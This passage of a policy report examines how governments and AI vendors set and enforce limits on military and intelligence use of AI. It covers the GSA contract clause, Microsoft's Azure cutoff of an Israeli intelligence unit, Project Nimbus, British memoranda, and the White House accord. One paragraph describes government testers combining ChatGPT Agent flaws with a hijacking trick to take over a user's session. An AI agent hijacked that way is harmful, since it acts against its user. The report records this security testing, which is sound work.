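Contractors objected mainly on commercial grounds. CGP (2026), a contractors' coalition, wanted to exempt incidental uses of AI and criticized a ban on any component made or controlled by a foreign entity. The GSA published a second draft on 17 June. It replaced the lawful-purpose license with one limited to each contract's purposes and scope and to the model's commercially available features, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The Professional Services Council (2026), a trade group, welcomed the narrower license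 but still wanted clearer scope and a phased start.

Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that three other companies, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, still had major objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Palantir asked the GSA to withdraw the rule.

The GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, effective 19 October. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) compares it with the June draft and lists no change that restores the broad license. The GSA probably also removed the ban on refusals, because the ban had been part of the license paragraph that the GSA rewrote, and neither Crowell & Moring nor FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* mentions it.

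The final clause still overrides conflicting company policies and terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). That matters less now that the license is narrower. For example, a usage policy that bans surveillance would not conflict with an order for a chatbot that answers questions about benefits unless the order's scope included surveillance. But an agency could recover most of what the GSA gave up by writing "any lawful purpose" into the scope of its order.

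Much of the later argument was about political bias. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and the March draft repeated those principles, including a ban on "ideological dogmas". The final clause requires only reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity. Tillipman greeted the change with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it a better balance, but warned that officials could still use the wording to coerce a vendor. The government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know exactly what that meant.

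The GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own rules that it can use immediately, and has promised formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, to make it a permanent regulation. The clause applies to new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The GSA planned to add it to its government-wide purchasing catalogue on 6 November.

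### Who owes what to whom

Most of the clause's duties fall on the seller, with short deadlines. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the seller has 72 hours to report a material violation or an incident affecting government data, and must give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model. The seller must also tell the agency within seven days if a change weakens the model's safety guardrails.

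In the March draft, the only failure with its own financial penalty was violating the "unbiased AI principles". A seller that lost its contract for this had to pay the reasonable cost of removing its system. The June draft added written notice and a chance to fix the problem first, and the final clause caps the seller's liability at 25 percent of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. But the final clause also lets the government suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the earlier drafts allowed suspension only until the seller fixed a performance problem.

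The government can enforce the remaining duties through general procurement law. An agency can terminate a contract for cause if the seller breaks its terms, and other agencies can see the termination when they award contracts. Willful failure to perform can get a company barred from federal contracts for years. The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly bills while hiding a serious breach.

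A seller has no comparable way to make an agency use AI responsibly. The final clause requires the model to give the government "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". The seller has to build these controls, but an agency's own rules determine whether anyone uses them. The seller must also provide a summary of the system's recorded steps in an audit trail. An inspector general could use that trail to reconstruct the mosque query months later. The seller probably could not, because logs of the query would fall under the clause's category for records that reveal an agency's nonpublic activities or methods.

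### Rules for the agency

The main rules for how agencies use AI come from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor the system, train the people who oversee it, and offer human review or an appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply and are supposed to stop using systems that fall short.

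These rules could protect the people in the mosque example, but only if the agency treated the model's list as a principal basis for action. If officers used the list as one lead among several, the agency could argue that the system was not high-impact. The rules also regulate how an agency uses AI but don't forbid particular purposes, so a well-tested surveillance program could comply.

An agency's own chief AI officer can waive the required practices for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing that following them would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations, and must report the waiver to the budget office. Agencies must also publish summaries of their waivers. But the agency mostly checks itself. The budget office can pressure it, and inspectors general and Congress's auditors can investigate, but the memorandum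 gives outsiders no right to sue.

It also exempts national security systems, which include those used for intelligence, for commanding troops and in weapons. It therefore doesn't cover most of the uses that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google tried to limit. Those uses are subject to the Constitution, the surveillance statutes, the laws of war and the Pentagon's own directives. Congress has added some reporting requirements. The defense act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Neither provision bans autonomous weapons.

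### Proposals in Congress

In April 2026 Congress was still far from passing limits on military AI, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. Advocates hoped to add them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets Pentagon policy. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wanted more openness about companies' dealings with the Pentagon and better testing before deployment.

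Another group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed a "five-second rule" for weapons that use AI, so that an operator has at least a few seconds to consider each decision. The group warned that otherwise the operator "can collapse into a rubber-stamping function". The published contract limits include no such minimum.

A minimum time would be easy to check in a system's logs. It would work for Michael's missile example, which left 90 seconds to react, but not for his drone swarm, because an officer who spent five seconds on each of 300 drones would need 25 minutes to approve them all. A workable law would have to let an officer approve a whole swarm at once or exempt defense against unmanned attackers. Five seconds is also far too short to find out whether a building is a school.

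By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The rules have no legal effect until both chambers pass the same text and it becomes law. The annual defense bill was still stalled in the Senate in early November.

Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) named total defense spending as the biggest obstacle to the defense bill, followed by how to respond to possible new military action against Iran. Defense Daily's *Kaine: NDAA Conference, DoD Approps Heading For Resolution On Similar Timeline* reported that Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, expected the defense bill and the Pentagon's spending bill to "get resolved at the same time". Any AI limits in the defense bill may therefore have to wait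 for an unrelated budget deal. If the current Congress ends on 3 January without passing the bill, the next Congress must start again.

Democrats will then control both chambers. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) expects Adam Smith and Jack Reed to chair the House and Senate armed services committees, and counted at least 255 Democratic seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, including allied independents. Those majorities are enough to write limits into a committee draft, but short of the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate and well short of the 290 House and 67 Senate votes needed to override a veto if every member votes. Attaching limits to the annual defense bill would help, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades and overrode Trump's veto of the bill for 2021.

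Surveillance has a longer legislative history. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying data on Americans that would otherwise require a court order. The Senate never voted on it. If it had become law, the Defense Intelligence Agency could not have kept buying Americans' phone locations without a warrant, and "all lawful uses" would have excluded much of what Anthropic feared.

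### What a statute would change

| | Limit in a seller's contract | Budget office rule | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The parties to that contract | Agencies, outside national security systems | Every agency Congress names, whichever model it uses |
| Who can sue | The company that holds the contract, usually for money | No outsider | Anyone to whom Congress gives that right, if they can show harm |
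| Who can change it | The two parties, in private | The White House | Congress, normally with the president's signature |

A statute would also tighten contracts companies have already signed. "Lawful" most likely means lawful at the time of use, as Howard and Versweyveld argued about OpenAI's agreement. That reading hurts OpenAI if the rules loosen but helps if Congress tightens them. Under that reading, a ban on searching purchased data about Americans would immediately exclude that use from every "any lawful use" contract, including Google's, without negotiation.

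It would protect whistleblowers better too, because an analyst who reported a breach of it would clearly be reporting lawbreaking.

Lawsuits would add less than the table suggests. People under surveillance would still have to show that the government had searched their data, and courts usually dismiss cases about military strikes abroad. Congress could get stronger enforcement by using its annual spending law to forbid the Pentagon to spend money on a particular use. Officials who knowingly and willfully break such a ban can face criminal penalties under the Antideficiency Act, though Congress would still need to find out about the spending.

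Statutes are also harder to correct. A badly drafted five-second rule might stay in force for years while weapons changed around it.

### Elected officials, vendors and gaps in the law

The government argues that elected officials, whom the public can vote out, should decide how the country fights. If every vendor added its own conditions, the military's powers would depend on which model an officer was using, and a company could change those powers by revising its usage policy. This is a strong objection to relying on usage policies permanently.

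Critics reply that the limits in a lawful-use clause come from laws Congress wrote before this technology existed. No statute specifically forbids autonomous weapons, and the government considers warrantless purchases of Americans' data lawful. When Congress has not addressed a use, the clause allows it and bars the seller from objecting. Tillipman adds that the government has shown what happens to a contractor that disagrees with its reading of the law.

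The government could argue that agencies normally buy things this way, just as an army does not need a truck maker's permission to choose a road, and that Congress can forbid a use whenever it wants. This argument would be more convincing if Congress could act quickly, or if members could see how the military uses these systems. The 2026 defense bill has been stuck for months, and the Pentagon has released few details of its AI contracts.

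The principle that elected officials should decide is a better argument for legislation than for the clause, because voters elect members of Congress but not the department lawyers who decide whether a particular search is lawful. The government's case against sellers' limits is strongest when it cannot buy another model, as when Claude was the only one cleared for classified work. That case weakened once the Pentagon had several suppliers willing to accept its terms.

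## Microsoft, Google and Amazon in Israel: terms enforced and terms signed away

No AI company is known to have cut off the Pentagon for breaking a usage limit, but in September 2025 Microsoft switched off some of the cloud and AI services it sold to an Israeli military unit, citing its ban on mass surveillance of civilians. Google and Amazon also sell cloud services to the Israeli government, under a contract that reportedly forbids them to cut off service in this way.

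### The phone-call archive

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the NSA. On 6 August 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. They relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*.

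Unit 8200's own servers had room only for the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit on a separate, customized area of Azure. Sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though it is unclear how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the army had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the archive had saved Israeli lives by helping prevent attacks.

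Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians. The army said Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's acknowledgment in May that it supplied Israel's defense ministry with Azure cloud and AI services, including language translation.

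### The review that found no breach

Fortune reported that the May statement was Microsoft's first public acknowledgement of its part in the war, nearly three months after an Associated Press investigation. In the statement, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to look further. The reviewers read documents and interviewed dozens of employees, and found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

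Microsoft admitted that the review was limited because the company cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what happens in the Israeli government's main cloud, which other companies run. But the phone-call archive was on Microsoft's own servers, so neither limit explains why the reviewers missed it.

More likely, they relied on what employees told them. According to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), some Microsoft engineers apparently knew the data included raw intelligence, and staff in Israel, some of them Unit 8200 veterans, appeared to understand its military purpose. IHRB concluded that the review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". An Israeli intelligence source told +972 that the unit was not supposed to tell Microsoft's Israeli executives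 exactly what it was storing, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out" when a spy agency runs out of space for audio files.

In May 2026 the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft headquarters had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open about how the ministry used the company's systems. Microsoft has not confirmed that anyone hid information. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, stepped down, and several of its governance managers reportedly left too. Microsoft France temporarily took over the Israeli business, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026).

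### Finding a breach without reading the data

On 15 August 2025, nine days after the report on Unit 8200, Microsoft opened a second review under the law firm Covington & Burling and said that its standard terms of service prohibit storing phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of civilians. The ministry had bought Azure on ordinary commercial terms, so these rules applied to it as they would to any other commercial customer.

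Microsoft's public statements describe the ban in varying ways and don't quote the clause behind it. In May the company summarized its rules as forbidding uses that inflict harm, or that affect people in ways "prohibited by law". Israel could have argued that its surveillance was lawful, and the army maintains that it follows international law. From August, Microsoft described a ban on mass surveillance with no exception for lawful programs. It could apply that reading without asking the customer or a judge because it was interpreting its own terms. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the government would have decided whether its surveillance was allowed.

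The company also could not look at the recordings, because it promises customers not to read their content in an investigation of this kind. Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, told employees in the memo *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had instead searched the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These showed how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands, and that it was using AI services.

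Records like these can support a suspicion but can't prove it. A cloud provider has to measure storage and computing to bill for them, so it can tell that a customer keeps thousands of terabytes in one place and runs AI tools. That pattern fits an archive of recorded calls, but it might also fit years of drone video. Smith therefore claimed only to have found evidence for "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. He thanked the newspaper because some of its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't see under its privacy commitments. Those sources knew what the files contained, and Microsoft's records made their account credible enough to act on.

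On 25 September, seven weeks after the article, Microsoft announced that it had disabled the services. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, it discussed the suspension with the ministry and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. Microsoft did not have to prove a breach first, so the burden fell on the customer. Under a standard Pentagon contract, the company would usually have had to keep supplying the service during the dispute.

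### What stopped and what continued

Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, for one unit. It continued to sell the ministry software, professional services, and other Azure cloud and AI services, and to do cybersecurity work for Israel. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign group of Microsoft employees, called the decision "significant and unprecedented" but complained that most of the contract remained intact.

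By then the unit had probably moved the archive. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* reported that the Dutch center had held up to 8,000 terabytes of the data and that the unit hastily moved it after the August article. Sources said it might be going to Amazon's cloud, and neither Amazon nor the army responded to questions. Israeli military officials later confirmed that the unit had backed up its data before losing access, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft disables cloud services for Israeli intel unit citing surveillance misuse*.

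Microsoft therefore ended its own part in the program, but there is no evidence that it ended the surveillance. By investigating first, it gave the customer time to move the archive. Freezing the account on the day of the article might have prevented this, but Microsoft would then have been acting only on a newspaper's report, against a customer whose files it had promised not to read.

Microsoft probably lost some business by enforcing the limit. Globes reported in 2026 that the ministry wanted a smaller contract when it renewed at the end of the year. Defense IT units had already moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, which would leave Microsoft mainly with simpler products such as desktop software.

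Microsoft closed the inquiry in early June 2026, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). Covington's findings had not changed since September, and nobody had examined the stored data. Microsoft promised tighter checks before signing national security contracts and periodic reviews of how its policies apply as projects or conflicts change. It had already given employees a way to report misuse anonymously.

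Microsoft is also reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. An employee cleared by the customer's government may owe that government secrecy about the facts that would reveal a breach. The Guardian reported that the investigators had considered whether Israeli staff felt divided loyalties. An anonymous reporting channel will help only if the people who understand the project want to use it.

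### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon jointly won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI services to Israel's government, including its military, for an initial seven years. Google has repeatedly assured the public and its staff that its usual rules apply. In 2024 a spokesperson said the contract covers ministries "who agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy".

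A 63-page overview on the Israeli government's procurement site contradicts this. According to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024), the overview says that Israel "adjusted" the suppliers' service agreements, that the adjusted terms "are the only terms that shall apply", and that the government "may make any use of any service" in the suppliers' catalogues. A second document, which covers other companies' software sold through Nimbus, rules out restrictions of any kind, "including 'permitted use' rules".

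Google replied that it had been clear about which terms govern the contract and that nothing had changed, but it would not discuss the adjusted terms. Google may have meant that the adjusted terms are also its own, but it linked to the public versions when it gave its assurance to Wired and Time. Israel's finance ministry calls the adjusted terms confidential. The overview shows that Google's public rules do not govern Nimbus, but not exactly what replaced them.

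In October 2025 the Guardian, with +972 and Local Call, reported on leaked finance ministry papers it had obtained, including a final version of the contract. The Wire republished the article as *No restrictions and a secret wink*. The contract reportedly bars Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their services, even if Israel breaks their terms of service or the companies change their policies. A company that restricted Israel's use would face a lawsuit for breach of contract and heavy financial penalties. According to the ministry's analysis, Israel may use any service as it likes provided it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

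This resembles the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause, because the buyer's own law is the main limit, but Nimbus appears to be stricter on the seller. OpenAI says it could end its Pentagon agreement if the government breached it. Under Nimbus, a company would reportedly owe money if it suspended service over a breach of the company's own policies.

Israeli officials wrote these terms because they expected the kind of trouble Microsoft later had. They feared that a foreign court might order the companies to cut Israel off, or that employees and shareholders might push them into it. One document warned that suppliers might decide "a certain customer is causing them damage" and refuse to sell to it. In a later memo, the government noted with satisfaction that the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their own terms. That willingness was reportedly one reason they won the contract over Microsoft.

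Google's lawyers and advisers warned before it signed its contract with Israel that it would have little power to enforce limits on use, so it knowingly gave up an important safeguard. In December 2020 a company lawyer, Edward du Boulay, told executives that Google would have to accept a "non negotiable contract" that Israel could change on its own, and that it would have "almost no ability to sue" for damages over breaches of the permitted uses. A confidential internal report obtained by The Intercept (2025) concluded that Google would be unable to fully monitor Israel's use of its software or prevent it from harming Palestinians. *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*, a New York Times report in Deccan Herald, found that Google's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants also warned that Israel might use its cloud for human rights violations in the West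 Bank, and that officials worried about the company's reputation.

### The reported secret signal

The leaked contract also reportedly requires the cloud companies to warn Israel secretly if a foreign court orders them to give investigators its data and forbids them to tell Israel. Within 24 hours of handing over the data, the company must pay Israel "special compensation" in shekels. The amount is the telephone dialing code of the country that issued the order, followed by zeros. An American order (+1) would mean a payment of 1,000 shekels, and an Italian one (+39) 3,900. If the company concluded that even this would reveal too much, it would pay 100,000 shekels, about $30,000, so Israel would learn that some country has its data but not which one.

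Several lawyers, including former US prosecutors, told the Guardian that the arrangement was highly unusual and might break the companies' duty to keep such orders secret. Other experts thought it might comply with the letter of the law. Israeli officials noted that the demand "might collide" with US law and could force a company to choose which obligation to violate.

Amazon said it had no "processes in place to circumvent our confidentiality obligations". Google called it "categorically wrong" to suggest that it would evade its legal duties, and Israel's finance ministry said the idea that it compels companies to break the law was baseless. In these statements, none of the three denied that the clause exists. Neither Amazon nor Google answered when asked whether it had ever sent the signal, and Google declined to confirm which of Israel's demands it had accepted.

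### Amazon and the photographs

In November 2026 the Guardian published documents on another military project. In early 2024 an Israeli army department known as Rolling Stone uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to run them through Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. The department told Amazon about the upload beforehand, according to Great Reporter's *The Cloud Behind the Genocide* (2026), a sharply critical account of the Guardian's disclosure. The army had taken the pictures mostly at checkpoints in Gaza and the West Bank, according to Newsbomb's *Guardian*, a Greek summary, which adds that Israel had also used Rekognition early in the war to identify hostages held by Hamas.

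A year earlier Amazon had told the Guardian that it does not have "visibility" into its customers' workloads. That may be true of the files themselves, but a customer can still tell Amazon what it plans to do. If the documents are accurate, Amazon knew of the project in advance, and its contract left it little room to object. Microsoft was free to object but says it did not know. EFF had written to both Nimbus companies asking how they keep their human rights promises. Google gave no substantive answer, and Amazon did not acknowledge the letter.

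### Whether Microsoft's method would work on classified US networks

Microsoft could act partly because the ministry had bought its service on Microsoft's own standard terms. The Pentagon has spent 2026 removing such terms from its AI contracts. Without them, a company that found mass surveillance on a classified network would have to show that the surveillance was illegal or breached a negotiated clause. OpenAI could cite its clause on domestic surveillance, but Google would have much less to rely on, because its contract reportedly says "should not."

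Microsoft also ran the servers, so it had usage records and could cut off service. OpenAI's cloud-only deployment could give it similar records and control. Anthropic says it has neither once it hands Claude over, and Google may have neither if its models run on isolated military hardware. Even a seller that received usage totals for billing would have to guess what they meant, as Microsoft did before the Guardian's sources explained them.

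Such sources are harder to replace than the servers. Some Israeli intelligence officers talked even though they handle secrets, so secrecy alone does not make exposure impossible. American reporters have also learned that the military used Claude in its operations in Venezuela and Iran. But leaking that a model was used in a raid is easier than showing that an analyst searched Americans' phone records in violation of an unpublished contract. An American who gave reporters classified evidence of such a search could face prosecution, and the whistleblower protections for contractors' employees do not cover leaks to the press.

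Pressure from investors and employees also mattered. In July 2025, 60 investors holding $80 million of Microsoft shares demanded a review of how it monitors customers who misuse its AI. Employees interrupted Nadella's speech at a company conference and occupied Smith's office. Microsoft fired five people over the protests, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*, and later did part of what the protesters wanted. The firings may discourage other employees from reporting misuse, even if the company gives them a channel for it.

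Israel's government could punish Microsoft only by taking its business elsewhere. The US government can do that too, but it can also shut a supplier out of other companies' defense work, as it did to Anthropic. Losing one unit's storage contract would hurt a company of Microsoft's size much less than such an exclusion.

Unit 8200 could also turn to other providers, because Israel already had a contract with Google and Amazon, which had reportedly agreed not to cut Israel off. The Pentagon now has several AI suppliers on lawful-use terms, so if one of them cut off a unit over surveillance, the unit could probably switch to another.

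## Agreements that say they are not binding: memoranda, testing deals and the White House accord

The Pentagon's and Israel's agreements with AI companies are contracts, even where their limits are weak. Governments and AI companies have also signed agreements that create no legal duties. The safety promises in these agreements mostly concern how a company tests and controls its models, so a company could keep every promise without limiting what a government does with the models.

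### The British memoranda

A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what two parties intend to do together. In March 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government had signed memoranda with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Cohere and Anthropic, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) handles them.

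Amodei signed Anthropic's memorandum in February 2025. The main safety promise in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, "will continue their research collaboration" on AI's capabilities and risks. The government also promised to prioritize privacy when it uses AI in public services, but it did not rule out any use.

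OpenAI's promises are looser. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published that July, commits the two sides to working together on security risks, but says only that this "may include" a program for sharing technical information, joint safety research and safeguards to protect the public. The memorandum also mentions possible work on justice, defense and security, but sets no limits on how the government would use the models there. OpenAI described the terms as "non-binding commitments to explore".

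Google DeepMind made the firmest promise. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published in December and active for 36 months, the company gives AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The text does not define "priority", so it is unclear how long before a release AISI would get a model. ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company, followed in June 2026. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026) provides for studies of whether people can recognize AI-generated voices.

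All four texts describe themselves as "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". English courts normally presume that businesses intend a commercial agreement to be binding, but they respect a clear statement to the contrary. In *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1925), a British paper supplier and its American distributor had signed an arrangement stating that it was not subject to the courts' jurisdiction. The House of Lords held that the arrangement had no legal force, but that the orders the supplier had accepted under it were binding contracts. Similarly, a memorandum could lead to an enforceable contract, but only the terms in that contract would be enforceable.

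DSIT has a reasonable motive for the wording, because a binding promise to work with one company could bias later competitions for government business. Google's memorandum says that signing it gives the company no advantage in those competitions.

A member of Parliament asked Narayan whether the government had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He named none in his answer (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but pointed to an assistant that Anthropic is developing for GOV.UK, the government's website, and to OpenAI's work with the Ministry of Justice. Anthropic says the assistant builds on its memorandum and will first help people find work.

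UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported less progress. In reply to a freedom-of-information request, the government confirmed that DSIT had "not undertaken any trials" under OpenAI's memorandum in more than seven months. Both answers can be true, because the reply covered DSIT and not the Ministry of Justice. But neither shows that OpenAI's memorandum led to any results.

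### Testing before release

AISI tests many models before companies release them, under voluntary agreements. Narayan told Parliament that OpenAI and Anthropic had each fixed "dozens" of vulnerabilities that AISI helped find before release. He did not describe any of them, so it is hard to know how serious they were or whether the companies would have found them anyway.

The clearest public example of a fix involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for its user. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, had found two security flaws in it. OpenAI's engineers had first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but CAISI's testers combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI itself, and could then take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI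 fixed the flaws within one business day. It had a strong commercial reason to, because the flaws put its own customers at risk.

CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The new agreements of 5 May 2026 let the government evaluate models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Those versions let testers see what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

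The agreements do not appear to be public, and nothing in the published descriptions makes a release depend on the test results. On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered a broader voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Its details were confidential, and 28 groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked him in September to publish it. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they warned that the government's early access gave it a power "to deny or restrict access for the general public". They also objected that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller ones.

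The British agreements do not give AISI a veto either. AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, and giving it that power would require legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). If AISI finds a dangerous flaw, it can tell the company and the government, but the company can still release the model.

### When the access stopped

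In September 2026 AISI published a letter disclosing that Anthropic had not given any organization outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1, then the latest Mythos model. Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

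Britain had no contract to enforce. Anthropic's memorandum was not binding, and it promised continued research with AISI but did not mention access before release. British ministers instead talked to the Americans. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the White House reversed its position after 17 days. Narayan then confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and said he was very confident that this would continue. But he conceded that a country dependent on foreign technology could not assume such an arrangement was permanent, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

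The White House's request was apparently not a legal order either, but it came from a government with far more power over both companies. Earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. When no court can enforce a promise, the side with more leverage usually decides how long it lasts. Technical skill doesn't explain the US government's greater influence, since CAISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

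### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways". An internal team will check these controls, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess them. A committee of the company's board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

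The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can apparently choose its own auditor. Under the quoted passages, the findings go to the board, and nothing in those passages requires a company to show them to the government or the public. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, so the companies will write much of what their auditors check.

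Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Palantir's Alex Karp among the executives who attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. Both companies supply AI to the Pentagon.

Even full compliance with the accord would not limit the Pentagon, because the accord addresses models that act against their developer's intentions. If a military unit directed a model to break into a foreign network, the hacking would be intended. Likewise, an auditor who found a company's controls working would have no reason to object if an analyst used the model to search purchased data about Americans.

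The press reported no dates in the accord, but the administration announced some after meeting the companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same day they are to announce a process for introducing controls on their models' behavior. They "committed" to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance, which does not oblige it to hold the meeting.

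The reports mention no penalty for missing a deadline. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that had hired no auditor by New Year's Day would face bad publicity and perhaps the president's displeasure. The administration could use its power as a customer to punish the company, but it would do so at its own discretion, and could just as easily overlook a failure by a company it favored.

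The public will be able to see whether a company has announced an auditor. It will be much harder to tell whether the auditor saw enough to judge the controls, unless the companies publish the terms of the work.

### How a public promise becomes binding

The simplest way to make a promise binding is to put it in a contract. The government could write the accord's four layers into its standard AI purchasing terms, and a company that falsely certified compliance could then face the same penalties as any other contractor. Contracts can also include promises by the government, as OpenAI's amended surveillance clause does for part of one red line.

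Consumer protection law offers another way to hold companies to their public claims. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. In 2020 the commission accused Zoom of falsely advertising end-to-end encryption, and Zoom settled by agreeing to a detailed security program. Only the commission can enforce Section 5, so Zoom's users could not have sued under it, but states have similar laws.

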